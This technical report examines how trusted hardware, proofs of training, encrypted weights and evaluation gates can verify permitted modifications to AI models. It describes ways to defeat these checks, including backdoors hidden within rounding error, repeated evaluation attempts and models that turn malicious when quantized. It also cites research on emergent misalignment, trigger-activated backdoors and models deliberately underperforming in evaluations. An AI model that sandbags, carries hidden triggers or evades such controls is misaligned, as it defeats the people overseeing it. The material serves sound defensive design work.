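Computing the multiset hash takes roughly 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, regardless of what the program then does with the record. This adds little to fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but it matters more when computing a dataset's statistics, which takes less than 4. A faster version based on elliptic curves cut the hashing time by 47%, but its running time depends on the data and could leak information, so it suits only public datasets. The parties need to compute a dataset's statistics only once and can reuse the quote for every model trained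 on it.

Signing took about a second, and hashing the 15-gigabyte model before and after fine-tuning took less than half a minute. Attesting a modification on a single server therefore adds almost no time. The two comparison runs for fine-tuning differed by ten minutes, far longer than the hashing took.

An analysis using Tamarin, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, confirmed the protocol's intended security properties. The analysis assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware is trustworthy. It excludes physical attacks, such as placing a device on the memory bus or swapping the GPU, and leaves side channels to other defences.

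Training across several machines remains an open problem, which the paper leaves to future work. Each machine could attest its own part of the dataset, and multiplying the partial hashes would give the hash of the whole. But the verifier would then have to check many quotes and decide what to do if one machine had misbehaved.

### Recording first and checking later

PAL\*M runs the entire modification on protected hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that trains on ordinary GPUs and uses protected hardware only for checks afterwards. It is meant for a different customer, a company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a secret model and wants proof that the provider did the agreed work. The company supplies the data and settings but never receives the weights.

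AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few training steps. For each block, the provider saves the numbers that pass between layers at the block's edges, along with the weights at its start and end, and sends the customer hashes of this data. The customer later picks some blocks to check, and a CPU with a TEE loads each one, confirms that the saved data matches the hashes, and repeats the calculation. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so if every block is correct, the whole training run is correct.

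With blocks of four layers and eight steps, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 21% longer than normal. The slowdown ranged from 18% to 36% across the three block sizes tested. Checking one block took 48 seconds. Storage is a heavier burden. The provider had to keep 146 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, the 52,000 examples in the PAL\*M experiment would need about 3.7 terabytes. The provider can delete the data after the check. It could also keep only the hashes and repeat the whole training when the customer asks for a check, which doubles the computation.

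The customer can save time by checking a random sample. If a provider has tampered with $k$ of $N$ blocks and the customer checks $m$, the chance of catching it is

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - \binom{N-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}.$$

Jin and colleagues give an example in which the provider has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks. Checking ten blocks detects the tampering about 65% of the time, but only 1% of the time if the provider has altered a single block. This is a serious weakness because ten hostile examples can undo a model's safety training.

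One proposed defense against poisoned data is to check the first layers at every step, because the data enter the model there. For 52,000 examples in batches of 16, this would require about 406 blocks and five and a half hours of CPU time at the measured rate. Several machines could share the work.

The recalculation never matches exactly, because CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently, so AFTUNE accepts small differences. The researchers tried to hide a backdoor within this margin and found that it needed changes to the weights orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. That test altered all the weights at once, and a provider that shifted them slightly at each of several hundred block edges might be able to hide a larger total change. When the model was answering requests, rounding errors in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 were large enough to hide an attack, so the researchers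 recommend using at least 32-bit numbers.

Jin and colleagues argue that training a large model entirely inside a TEE is impractical. This holds for the hardware they tested, a CPU with 16 gigabytes of protected memory, which made training a small image model about 30 times slower. It no longer holds for every large model, since PAL\*M fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B inside a protected virtual machine and GPU. AFTUNE is still useful for chips that have no confidential mode, but it leaves the weights readable throughout training. This is a drawback for the bank's developer because the bank could copy them. The cloud provider doesn't have this problem because it owns the secret model.

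### Re-running the training

AFTUNE still relies on a TEE for its checks. A suspicious government may want evidence that would remain valid even if every attestation key had leaked. The most direct way to get it is to repeat the training on other hardware.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method called *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. During training, the developer saves a series of checkpoints

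$$(W_i, I_i, A_i), \qquad i = 0, \dots, T,$$

where $W_i$ is the set of weights, $I_i$ lists the data that produced them, and $A_i$ holds other necessary information, such as the state of the training algorithm. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the saved weights. Checking every interval amounts to repeating the entire training.

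The method's weak point is that the verifier has to allow for rounding differences, so a forger can look for invented checkpoints and data whose errors stay just within the allowance. Asokan cites attacks on the method published in 2022 and 2023, the later one in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Duddu and colleagues also conclude that a dishonest trainer can easily evade the method.

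Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded with additional checks. They define a *proof of training data* as any protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In their method, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed that determines the shuffling and other random choices, so it cannot search afterwards for a seed that supports a false account of the training.

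The other check relies on the fact that a model predicts an example unusually well for a short time after training on it. The verifier can test a checkpoint on the data that the trainer claims to have just used. If the model shows no such temporary overfitting, it probably did not train on those data at that point. In experiments, the combined checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

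The overfitting test can only check examples the verifier already has. It can confirm that a government used the agreed dataset, but it cannot directly search for ten hostile examples that nobody has disclosed. Repeating the relevant steps could still reveal them if they change the weights by more than the rounding allowance.

A full set of checkpoints, data and settings is called a *training transcript*. Shavit has proposed re-running such transcripts on a neutral cluster that neither side could tamper with alone. The two governments would then not have to trust each other's machines, though they would have to agree on who builds and guards the cluster. Two governments that already share a model and a public dataset could send both to the cluster, but the bank could not send its loan letters.

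The parties could also remove most of the rounding problem by agreeing on the same chips and software and on settings that make the computation repeatable. The neutral cluster should then reproduce the weights bit for bit, and the verifier could compare hashes without allowing any error. AFTUNE depends on exact repetition when it reconstructs states that the provider did not save. AFTUNE reports that one of its image models contained operations without a repeatable version, so the parties would need to check that a model's operations are repeatable before agreeing on it.

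### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the bank prove that it had trained the model correctly without revealing the weights or the letters. The developer would not have to trust a chip. The bank first publishes *commitments*, short values that fix the weights and data without disclosing them. It then proves mathematically that training from the committed inputs produces the committed new weights.

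*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such proofs for LoRA fine-tuning. They cover all three parts of a training step: running the model on the data, working out how each trainable number contributed to the error, and updating those numbers. Most of this work is matrix multiplication. To prove that $C = AB$ without showing the matrices, the prover represents each as a polynomial whose values include all the matrix's entries. A procedure called *sumcheck* reduces the claim about the whole product to a claim about the polynomials at one random point. If the product is wrong, the claim at that point will almost certainly fail.

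For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the exchange takes 36 rounds, although the multiplication involves almost 69 billion products. The chance of missing an error is on the order of 36 divided by the size of the number system, which designers make extremely large. The verifier does little work, but the prover still has to process every number.

Some parts of a language model, such as the softmax function that turns scores into proportions, do not reduce to addition and multiplication. For these the method uses a public table of permitted values and proves that every secret value $s_i$ appears among the table's values $t_j$. The proof checks the identity

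$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

at a random number $\beta$, where $m_j$ counts how often the prover used table entry $t_j$. For the secret values 2, 2 and 3 and a table containing 1, 2 and 3, the counts are 0, 2 and 1. If one of the secret values were 4, no set of counts would make the two sides equal for every $\beta$, and a random $\beta$ would almost certainly expose the difference.

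Liao and colleagues report experiments on models with up to 13 billion parameters, larger than any in the PAL\*M tests, and describe the overhead as reasonable. Earlier costs give grounds for caution:

| Task | Cost | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Training a simple statistical classifier on 262,144 records (2023) | 72 seconds per pass, including the proof | Duddu and colleagues |
| Training VGG11, an image classifier (2024) | About 15 minutes per training step | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
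| Producing one token with a 13-billion-parameter language model (2024) | Up to 15 minutes | Jin and colleagues |

Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples in batches of 16 takes about 3,250 steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving the whole run would take more than a month, even for an image classifier with a small fraction of Llama's parameters. LoRA reduces the work because most weights stay fixed, but each step's proof still has to cover a run through the whole model. Jin and colleagues say zkLoRA supports only LoRA because of the proving overhead. The researchers who cite these figures have a stake in the comparison because they are proposing hardware-based alternatives, but the figures come from the cryptographers' own papers.

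Like a quote, a zero-knowledge proof covers only the run it describes. The bank could still train a second copy without producing a proof.

### When a second check is worth its cost

For the bank, attestation is probably enough to prove an individual fine-tuning. It takes a few minutes at most, and forging a quote would mean defeating Intel's protections and risking a lawsuit. If the developer wanted stronger proof, a TEE from another manufacturer could repeat the training on the bank's premises. The letters would stay there, and a forger would have to defeat two companies' chips.

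The two governments have more reason to use both methods. A state that extracted a key from a processor could sign any history it liked, and every quote would pass. But it could not easily make a neutral cluster reproduce weights that the recorded training did not produce. The inspectors would know which files to ask for, because the quotes contain the hashes of the old model, the new model and the data. The state would have to hand over matching files or admit that it could not.

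How much of the computation inspectors should repeat depends on the size of the modification. The PAL\*M fine-tuning took four and a half hours on one GPU, so inspectors could repeat all of it on a neutral cluster and avoid the weaknesses of sampling. Retraining a frontier model would occupy a large data centre for much longer, so they could repeat only a sample of the steps. A sample would probably expose a wholly invented run but could miss a single altered step. The inspectors would do better to check the data at every step and repeat the full computation for a random selection of steps.

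## Encrypted weights and conditional keys

Valid quotes for permitted changes cannot show that the bank made no others, because it could have trained a readable copy of the weights on another computer without producing a quote.

Frequent attestation does little to expose unreported changes. If the developer demanded a quote every minute from every server it knows of, the bank would struggle to restart one of them with other software unnoticed. But fine-tuning on ten hostile examples takes one GPU a few minutes, and the developer cannot demand quotes from a GPU it doesn't know about. Wherever it is made, an unreported change requires a readable copy of the weights.

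A hardware control can work by keeping readable copies of the weights away from the holder. The bank stores only encrypted weights. A key service checks each machine that requests the key and releases the key only to machines running approved code. If the control holds, the service's log records every time a machine received the key and could read the weights, whether or not the bank reported it.

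The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. The starting model $M_0$ arrives encrypted. If version $M_i$ is readable only inside approved programs, only those programs can change it. If they perform only permitted operations and encrypt every model they write out, $M_{i+1}$ is also readable only inside approved programs. Every descendant of $M_0$, including any the bank never mentions, therefore came from permitted operations. The argument fails if someone has kept a readable copy of any version, if an approved program can write one out, if someone can trick the key service into releasing keys to unapproved code, or if the bank can read protected memory.

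### From signed image to readable weights

NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models, last updated in June 2026, applies this control to inference. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence.

The model provider first builds and signs a virtual machine image. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server, the software it needs to use the GPU, and small programs for start-up, attestation and health checks. It has no remote login. The provider encrypts the weights and writes a policy stating which measurements are required to release the key. It then loads the key and the policy into a key-management service on the customer's premises.

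The customer starts the image with the GPU in confidential mode. An attestation service sends a nonce and checks the evidence that the virtual machine returns about itself and its GPU. If the evidence passes, a *key broker* confirms who is asking and sends the key through an encrypted channel. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

The key is tiny compared with the model, so the encrypted weights can stay on an ordinary disk. Many systems add a second layer, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) calls *envelope encryption*. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key that never leaves the key service encrypts the data key. The machine sends the encrypted data key to the service with its evidence, and the service returns the data key in a form that only that machine can read.

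Any update to the operating system, the drivers or the inference server changes the measurements, so the machine gets no key until someone approves the new measurements. This also applies in emergencies. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the customer replace a failed virtual machine, but a replacement with a changed component has to wait for approval.

A developer can test much of this before entrusting real weights to the bank. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* suggests using a harmless test key and sending requests that should fail, including ones from an altered image, a machine with a different number of virtual processors, and a machine whose GPU is outside confidential mode. Passing these tests shows only that the key service rejects obvious attempts to cheat.

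The architecture is available commercially. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses the security company Fortanix for attestation and keys. NVIDIA validated it on Dell servers with AMD processors and eight Blackwell GPUs each. The standard packages for one widely used release of Ubuntu lacked features the host needs, so operators had to install special builds or a newer release. NVIDIA also says Deepgram, a voice AI company, uses the underlying technology on customers' premises.

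### When the program writes new weights

Unlike an inference program, which only reads weights, a fine-tuning program also writes them, and NVIDIA's architecture does not cover fine-tuning. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave it out of scope, but they sketch the central idea of training inside a TEE and encrypting the finished model before it leaves. The rest of the design below is extrapolated from their sketch and NVIDIA's rules for inference.

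The bank would start an approved fine-tuning program, which would obtain the key to $M_0$ in the usual way. After training, the program would generate a new data key inside protected memory, encrypt $M_1$ with it and ask the key service to store or wrap that key. It would write $M_1$ to the bank's disk only after these steps.

The new key also needs a policy. If the bank's administrators could supply it, they could list their own image and obtain the key to $M_1$. The key service should therefore copy the policy from $M_0$ to $M_1$ automatically, or apply one that the parties agreed on in advance. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* already requires someone to register each new model file and retire old keys under the model provider's policy. In the bank's case, the fine-tuning program would have to register the new file, because the developer has never seen the new weights.

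Training also produces much besides the finished model. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access readable weights or intermediate results to be inside the attested environment. Applied to training, that rule covers at least the following.

| Material | Reason to protect it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Each one is a usable version of the model. An edited checkpoint would also carry the edit into the finished model when training resumes. |
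| Optimizer state | It contains running averages of past corrections and often a more precise copy of the weights. |
| Adapters | The bank could edit one, or write its own, and load it beside the approved weights. |
| Gradients sent between servers | These are the corrections from each training step, and changing them changes what the model learns. |
| Logs and sample outputs | A careless or malicious program could leak weights through them in small pieces. |

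When an 8-billion-parameter model is fully fine-tuned with the common optimizer Adam, a complete checkpoint is typically about 112 gigabytes, made up of 16 gigabytes of working weights, 32 gigabytes for the more precise copy and 64 gigabytes of running averages. LoRA needs far less data because the optimizer tracks only the adapter.

NVIDIA requires temporary unencrypted files to stay inside the protected virtual machine, which deletes them at shutdown. This suits inference, but a training run that takes weeks would lose all its work in a power cut. The training program therefore has to save encrypted checkpoints to outside storage.

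These files need protection against changes as well as secrecy, because with some kinds of encryption the bank could change the weights by altering the encrypted data, without reading them. *Authenticated encryption* adds a short tag that only someone with the key can compute, and decryption fails if the file has changed. This also guards against home-made adapters. If the serving program loads only adapters that decrypt correctly under an approved key, any adapter it loads must have come from a program that had that key.

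The standard method, AES-GCM, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a 140-gigabyte model needs at least three pieces. If two versions shared a key and each piece had only its own tag, the bank could combine pieces of $M_1$ and $M_2$ into a model that no approved program had made, and every tag would still be valid. The program can prevent this by using a new key for each version and including each piece's position when it calculates the tag. New keys also address a warning from Pattern Labs and Anthropic that model weights are large enough to exceed the safe limits for a single key.

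The bank also has data to protect, because language models can memorize passages from their training data and $M_1$ may contain parts of the loan letters. If the developer alone decides which programs receive the key to $M_1$, it could approve one that extracts those passages. NVIDIA's architecture does not protect the customer against a malicious image from the model provider. The bank would want to inspect the image, block all its outgoing connections except those to the key service, and be able to veto new programs.

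NVIDIA FLARE comes close to this arrangement. It is a framework for federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. It can run training in a locked virtual machine that may use only encrypted disk partitions, and a key broker withholds the disk keys until attestation succeeds. A training job therefore cannot save readable weights to the host's disk. Disk encryption does not determine which model the job may load next, or under what rules.

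### A policy that travels with the weights

NVIDIA's architecture keeps the release policy in the key service's configuration. The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, instead puts the policy in a file that accompanies the model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The model's builder and a *custodian*, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest.

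As in Cohere's service, the machine ties a temporary public key to its attestation. The custodian encrypts the model key with that public key, so the bank gains nothing by forwarding another server's quote. The custodian must also record beforehand which manifest applies to which model. Otherwise the bank could write a lenient manifest, sign it with its own keys and present it as the policy.

Siddique ran a small demonstration in which the software released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested the decision rule but not the hardware. The 91 public test cases don't test the hardware either. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says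 it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

Some of the test cases concern the lineage of derived models, which is closer to the bank's problem than anything in NVIDIA's architecture.

| Design | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's architecture with Fortanix | Inference on customers' machines | Commercially supported |
| NVIDIA FLARE | Federated training | Documented software |
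| Weight Custody Manifest | Key release, renewal and derivative models | Developer preview |
| *Confidential Inference Systems* | Inference, with a brief sketch of confidential training | Paper design |
| Key release for permitted modifications, with inherited policies | The bank and the treaty | Inference from the other designs |

### Who keeps the keys

Anyone who can make the key service release a key can read the model, so all these designs depend on who runs that service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for it.

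A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option because it can often check attestations without extra software. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, add themselves to the list of permitted users and decrypt the model, all without breaking any encryption or forging an attestation quote. The cloud company could also decrypt the model this way.

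The model owner can instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes the cloud company's access, but the owner has to build secure software that checks attestations correctly and communicates over an outside network.

The remaining option is to run the key service inside the TEE, where it generates the key and never releases it. The research organization RAND recommends isolating keys this way for models whose theft would be most dangerous. But many protected virtual machines have no safe permanent storage. If the key exists only in memory, a power failure erases it and the model can no longer be decrypted.

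NVIDIA's sequence puts the key service on the customer's premises, even though the model provider controls the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would object if only software protected that policy, because whoever controls the host could bypass it. A tamper-resistant hardware module or a TEE would protect it better. NVIDIA says its architecture can't defend against a dishonest key administrator. The bank's developer would do better to run the key service itself or hire an outside company such as Fortanix, which offers a key service online.

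Neither government in the treaty could accept the other's unsupervised key service as evidence. If government A ran the service for its own copy of the model, it could release the key to any program and delete the log entry. If government B ran it, A would need B's permission to use its own copy. Having a neutral body run the service would avoid both problems, but both governments would have to trust that body's staff and computers.

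They could also split the key. In *secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, a key becomes a point on a curve, and each party gets a different point. To let any two of three parties recover the key, the curve is a straight line,

$$f(x) = s + ax \pmod q,$$

where $s$ is the key and $a$ is a random number. With $s = 42$, $a = 17$ and $q = 101$, government A receives $f(1) = 59$, government B receives $f(2) = 76$ and the neutral body receives $f(3) = 93$. A and the neutral body can calculate that the line rises by 34 over two steps, or 17 per step, and that $f(0)$ is therefore 42. A alone learns nothing, because a line through its point could start at any value of $s$.

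A TEE could generate and split the key so that nobody ever sees all of it. When a machine asked for access, each party would check the quote against its own list of approved programs and send its share encrypted for that machine. The complete key would exist only in protected memory. If two of three shares were required, no single party could release the key or block it, but two could still conspire against the third. Requiring all three shares would prevent that, but any party could then block the model, and losing one share would mean losing the model permanently.

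Changes to the list of approved programs need equal care, since adding one bad program has the same effect as handing over the key. Phala's system can keep the list on a public blockchain. Several people must sign each change, and it takes effect only after a waiting period, so outsiders have time to notice an unexpected program and object.

As a simpler precaution for the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. This could suit modification better than inference, because the bank may restart its inference servers at any hour but might fine-tune the model only four times a year. The developer could keep the fine-tuning program off the approved list between sessions and read the log after each one.

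### Expiry and revocation

A machine that has received the key can keep using it after the key is disabled. In the test NVIDIA lists for a disabled key, decryption fails when the service next starts. A server that is already running has the key in memory and may not restart for months.

The Weight Custody Manifest therefore requires each machine to renew its authorization regularly. A machine that fails to renew in time must stop serving and erase the key. Siddique notes that this depends on a suitable clock. The bank controls the machine's surroundings, and if the bank could slow the clock to a tenth of its normal speed, a one-day authorization would last ten days. Siddique also notes that a change of status in a Python program does not prove that the key has gone from memory.

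The parties have to choose how long each authorization lasts. Suppose it lasts $T$ hours and the machine tries to renew it every $r$ hours. A revocation takes effect within $T$ hours, and the machine can keep running through any outage of up to $T - r$ hours. With $T = 24$ and $r = 1$, the developer may have to wait a day to stop a machine, and the bank can tolerate 23 hours without the key service. Cutting $T$ to two hours makes revocation much faster, but an outage of little more than an hour could then stop the model.

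Old programs need revoking too. Suppose the developer finds a bug that lets an attacker take control of an approved fine-tuning image, and issues a corrected one. If the old measurement stays on the list, the bank can start the old image, collect a key and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". NVIDIA advises operators to preserve old measurements when updating an image so they can return to a working version. The developer can keep them on file, but the key service should refuse them once the version has a known flaw.

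Revocation cannot take back a leaked key. The bank may have kept the encrypted file, and changing the master key doesn't change the data key that opens it. Theft of the encrypted weights is also a lasting risk, because a thief can store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. If the key has not leaked, destroying every copy of it makes all the encrypted files useless at once.

### When the key does not arrive

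If the key service is down or refuses a request, NVIDIA's architecture requires the workload to *fail closed*, meaning the machine does not run the model. Otherwise, the bank could unplug a network cable and keep running the model without permission.

The key service therefore has to be at least as reliable as the model. The bank could run several copies of it in different places, though each copy is another target for an attacker. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for a related version of the architecture, leaves this redundancy to the operator. A fine-tuning program whose authorization is about to expire should write an encrypted checkpoint before it erases the key, or the bank will lose the work done since the previous checkpoint.

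The developer could also withhold the key deliberately. In a dispute over fees, it could disable a model that the bank had trained on its own letters and built into its business. To guard against this, the contract could give an escrow company a share of the key and state when the company must cooperate. This would also help if the developer went bankrupt and its key service disappeared.

A government would find such a dependency much harder to accept. By withholding A's key during a crisis, B could shut down a system that A may by then rely on for defence or public services. If two of three shares were required, B could no longer block A alone, but A would still need the neutral body's share, and B might put pressure on that body. The treaty could let machines that are already running continue for a month without renewal. This would give A time to challenge a refusal, but B would have to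 accept that A could keep using a forbidden program for a month after its approval ended.

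## Turning rules into checks and keeping the record of versions

A key service can enforce a list of approved programs, but contracts and treaties are written in ordinary language. The bank's contract might allow it to "adapt the model to its correspondence, provided that the safeguards remain effective". Before a machine can apply this rule, the parties have to turn it into yes-or-no questions that a program can answer.

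### From sentences to tests

The test $P$, which decides whether the rules permit a modification, can combine several conditions that must all hold:

$$P = [h(M_{i-1}) \in L_M] \land [h(D_i) \in L_D] \land [h(f_i) \in L_f] \land [C_i \le C_{\max}] \land [s(M_i) \ge s_{\min}] \land [k \ge n].$$

The old model, the data and the program with its settings must each appear on an approved list $L$. The total computation $C_i$ must stay within a cap, the new model must score at least $s_{\min}$ in an evaluation, and the number of valid signatures $k$ must be at least the required number $n$.

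| Rule | What the machine checks |
|---|---|
| Start from the purchased model or an approved descendant | Hash of the old model, including any adapter |
| Train only on the agreed dataset | Hash of the data |
| Use only this method and these settings | Measurement of the program and hash of its configuration |
| Use at most $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations | Running count |
| Get three of five approvers to sign | Signatures, against a list of public keys |
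| Still refuse 99% of a set of hostile requests | Evaluation inside the protected environment |
| Add no dangerous capability | No known test |

The compute cap has to apply to the total operations along a model's lineage. If it applied to each run separately, the bank could avoid it by splitting one long run into ten short ones. Full training needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples of 500 tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

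Merging models can cause computation to be counted twice. Suppose $M_1$ took 3 units of computation, and the bank derives two models from it, using 1 more unit for one and 2 for the other. If it merges them, adding their totals of 4 and 5 gives 9, although the bank used only 6. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for AI chips that enforce rules, addresses the same problem when many accelerators exchange results. It avoids double counting by keeping a separate total for each source. A compute cap also does little to protect safeguards, because a few minutes of training can remove them.

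Some rules concern properties of the run that leave no trace in the finished model. Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, call these properties *ephemeral* and give the computation's location and energy use as examples. An auditor can recompute a dataset's statistics years later but can't determine where a machine was during training, so the protected environment has to record its location at the time. Akkus and Rimac's system can include such readings in its certificates, but they leave the readings' accuracy to future work.

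The bank's loan letters need a different check, because the developer cannot put the hash of letters it has never seen on an approved list. As with PAL\*M's dataset statistics, a public program can examine the letters inside a TEE, and CACTEE turns the program's findings into a certificate that outsiders can check later. The program could easily certify that every letter dates from the past five years. Certifying that no letter contains training examples for harmful behaviour would require some judgment, which a language model might supply. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar approach for accelerators, in which a language model reviews computing logs on the premises and outputs only its conclusion.

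### Approved data, unexpected behaviour

Even a careful review of the training data may not show what the model will learn. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

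The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They first reported it in 2025 and reproduced it in open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Their conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, also reports that the wider misbehaviour did not appear when the requests for insecure code came with a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security. Screening only the code could not have distinguished the two datasets.

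Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Nature paper suggests that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and argues that the narrow training wears away the earlier safety training. If that is right, an evaluation after each modification should include the original safety tests, even those that seem unrelated to the new task.

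An expert could find something to object to in insecure code, but the data in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, look entirely innocent. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. The student, which had never seen the instruction, began to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

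Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models and found the effect fragile. It was weak when the rank of the LoRA adapter was very low or very high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Llama 3.1 did not show it. They could not test whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

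The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After Nief and colleagues trained it under the prompt "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI" on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share was 97.9% in tests with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who tested only with the default prompt would have missed the increase.

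This fragility makes accidental transmission less worrying, but it is less reassuring about a dishonest bank, which could choose the rank and the prompt itself. The experiments show that a clean-looking dataset is weak evidence about the model, so auditors should test the finished model with the prompt it will use in service. Liking wolves is harmless, however, and the experiments don't show that anyone could disable a safeguard through loan letters.

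### An evaluation as a gate

The key service can require a model to pass such a test before it is used. After fine-tuning, $M_1$ would remain encrypted, and at first only the evaluation program could obtain its key. The serving program would get the key once the evaluation program had signed a pass for the hash of $M_1$. In the talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (Davidad), who developed the original idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), proposed a similar arrangement for large training runs. The hardware would encrypt the weights and allow their extraction only after the evaluations succeed.

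Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of the evaluation step. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and the questions. A TEE generates a key pair and attests the public key. The model's owner encrypts the weights with this key and sends them to the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the program and questions. Neither sees the other's material, so the owner cannot train the model to answer those particular questions.

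The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, which prevents the auditor's program and the model's code from tampering with the rest of the system. It releases only an overall result, with a quote that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. A public log stores the quote. When the model later goes into service, another TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the log and runs the model only if they match. Each answer can carry an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

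The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with ordinary cloud machines, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks: exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The three CPU setups below used 4-bit weights, and the GPU used 16-bit weights.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Exam accuracy |
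|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, generating 50,000 tokens would take seven and a half hours in the enclave and about four minutes on the GPU. The enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the price of the four-core CPU without an enclave. Most of the cost comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the B200 measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest the overhead could be far smaller.

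When a rule sets a minimum accuracy, the same model can pass or fail by chance. The same 4-bit model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% because it chose its words partly at random. It would have passed a 50% threshold twice and failed once. More questions, or settings that remove the randomness, would make the result steadier.

A dishonest bank could exploit this noise by repeating the test until its model passes. Suppose a model passes if at most 12 of 500 answers are toxic, and the bank's model produces toxic answers 3% of the time. That is 15 toxic answers on average, so the model should fail, but it has about one chance in four of passing. With five attempts, using fresh random choices each time, the chance of passing at least once rises above 75%. The evaluation program therefore has to record every attempt, including the failures, and the rules have to limit how many the bank may make.

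The gate should also test the exact version that will go into service. Attestable Audits can quantize a large model inside the TEE, test the smaller version and treat the result as valid for the large one. But quantization can change behaviour, so a pass for one version is poor evidence about another. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers prepared models that seemed harmless at full precision and became malicious once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%.

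### Rules that no test settles

An evaluation samples a model's behaviour. If a model fails on 1% of requests, 500 random requests will expose the failure more than 99% of the time, but if it fails on 0.1%, they will miss it about 60% of the time. A model can also be built to fail only on requests that no auditor would think of. *Emergent Misalignment* describes models that learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They also misbehaved in other ways, but only when the trigger was present, so testers who didn't know it would have seen nothing wrong.

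An auditor also cannot test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ prompts of 100 tokens. The claim that a change "adds no dangerous capability" covers all of them, as well as what a skilled user could achieve with further tools or training. Schnabl and colleagues mention another obstacle, that models may deliberately underperform during an evaluation.

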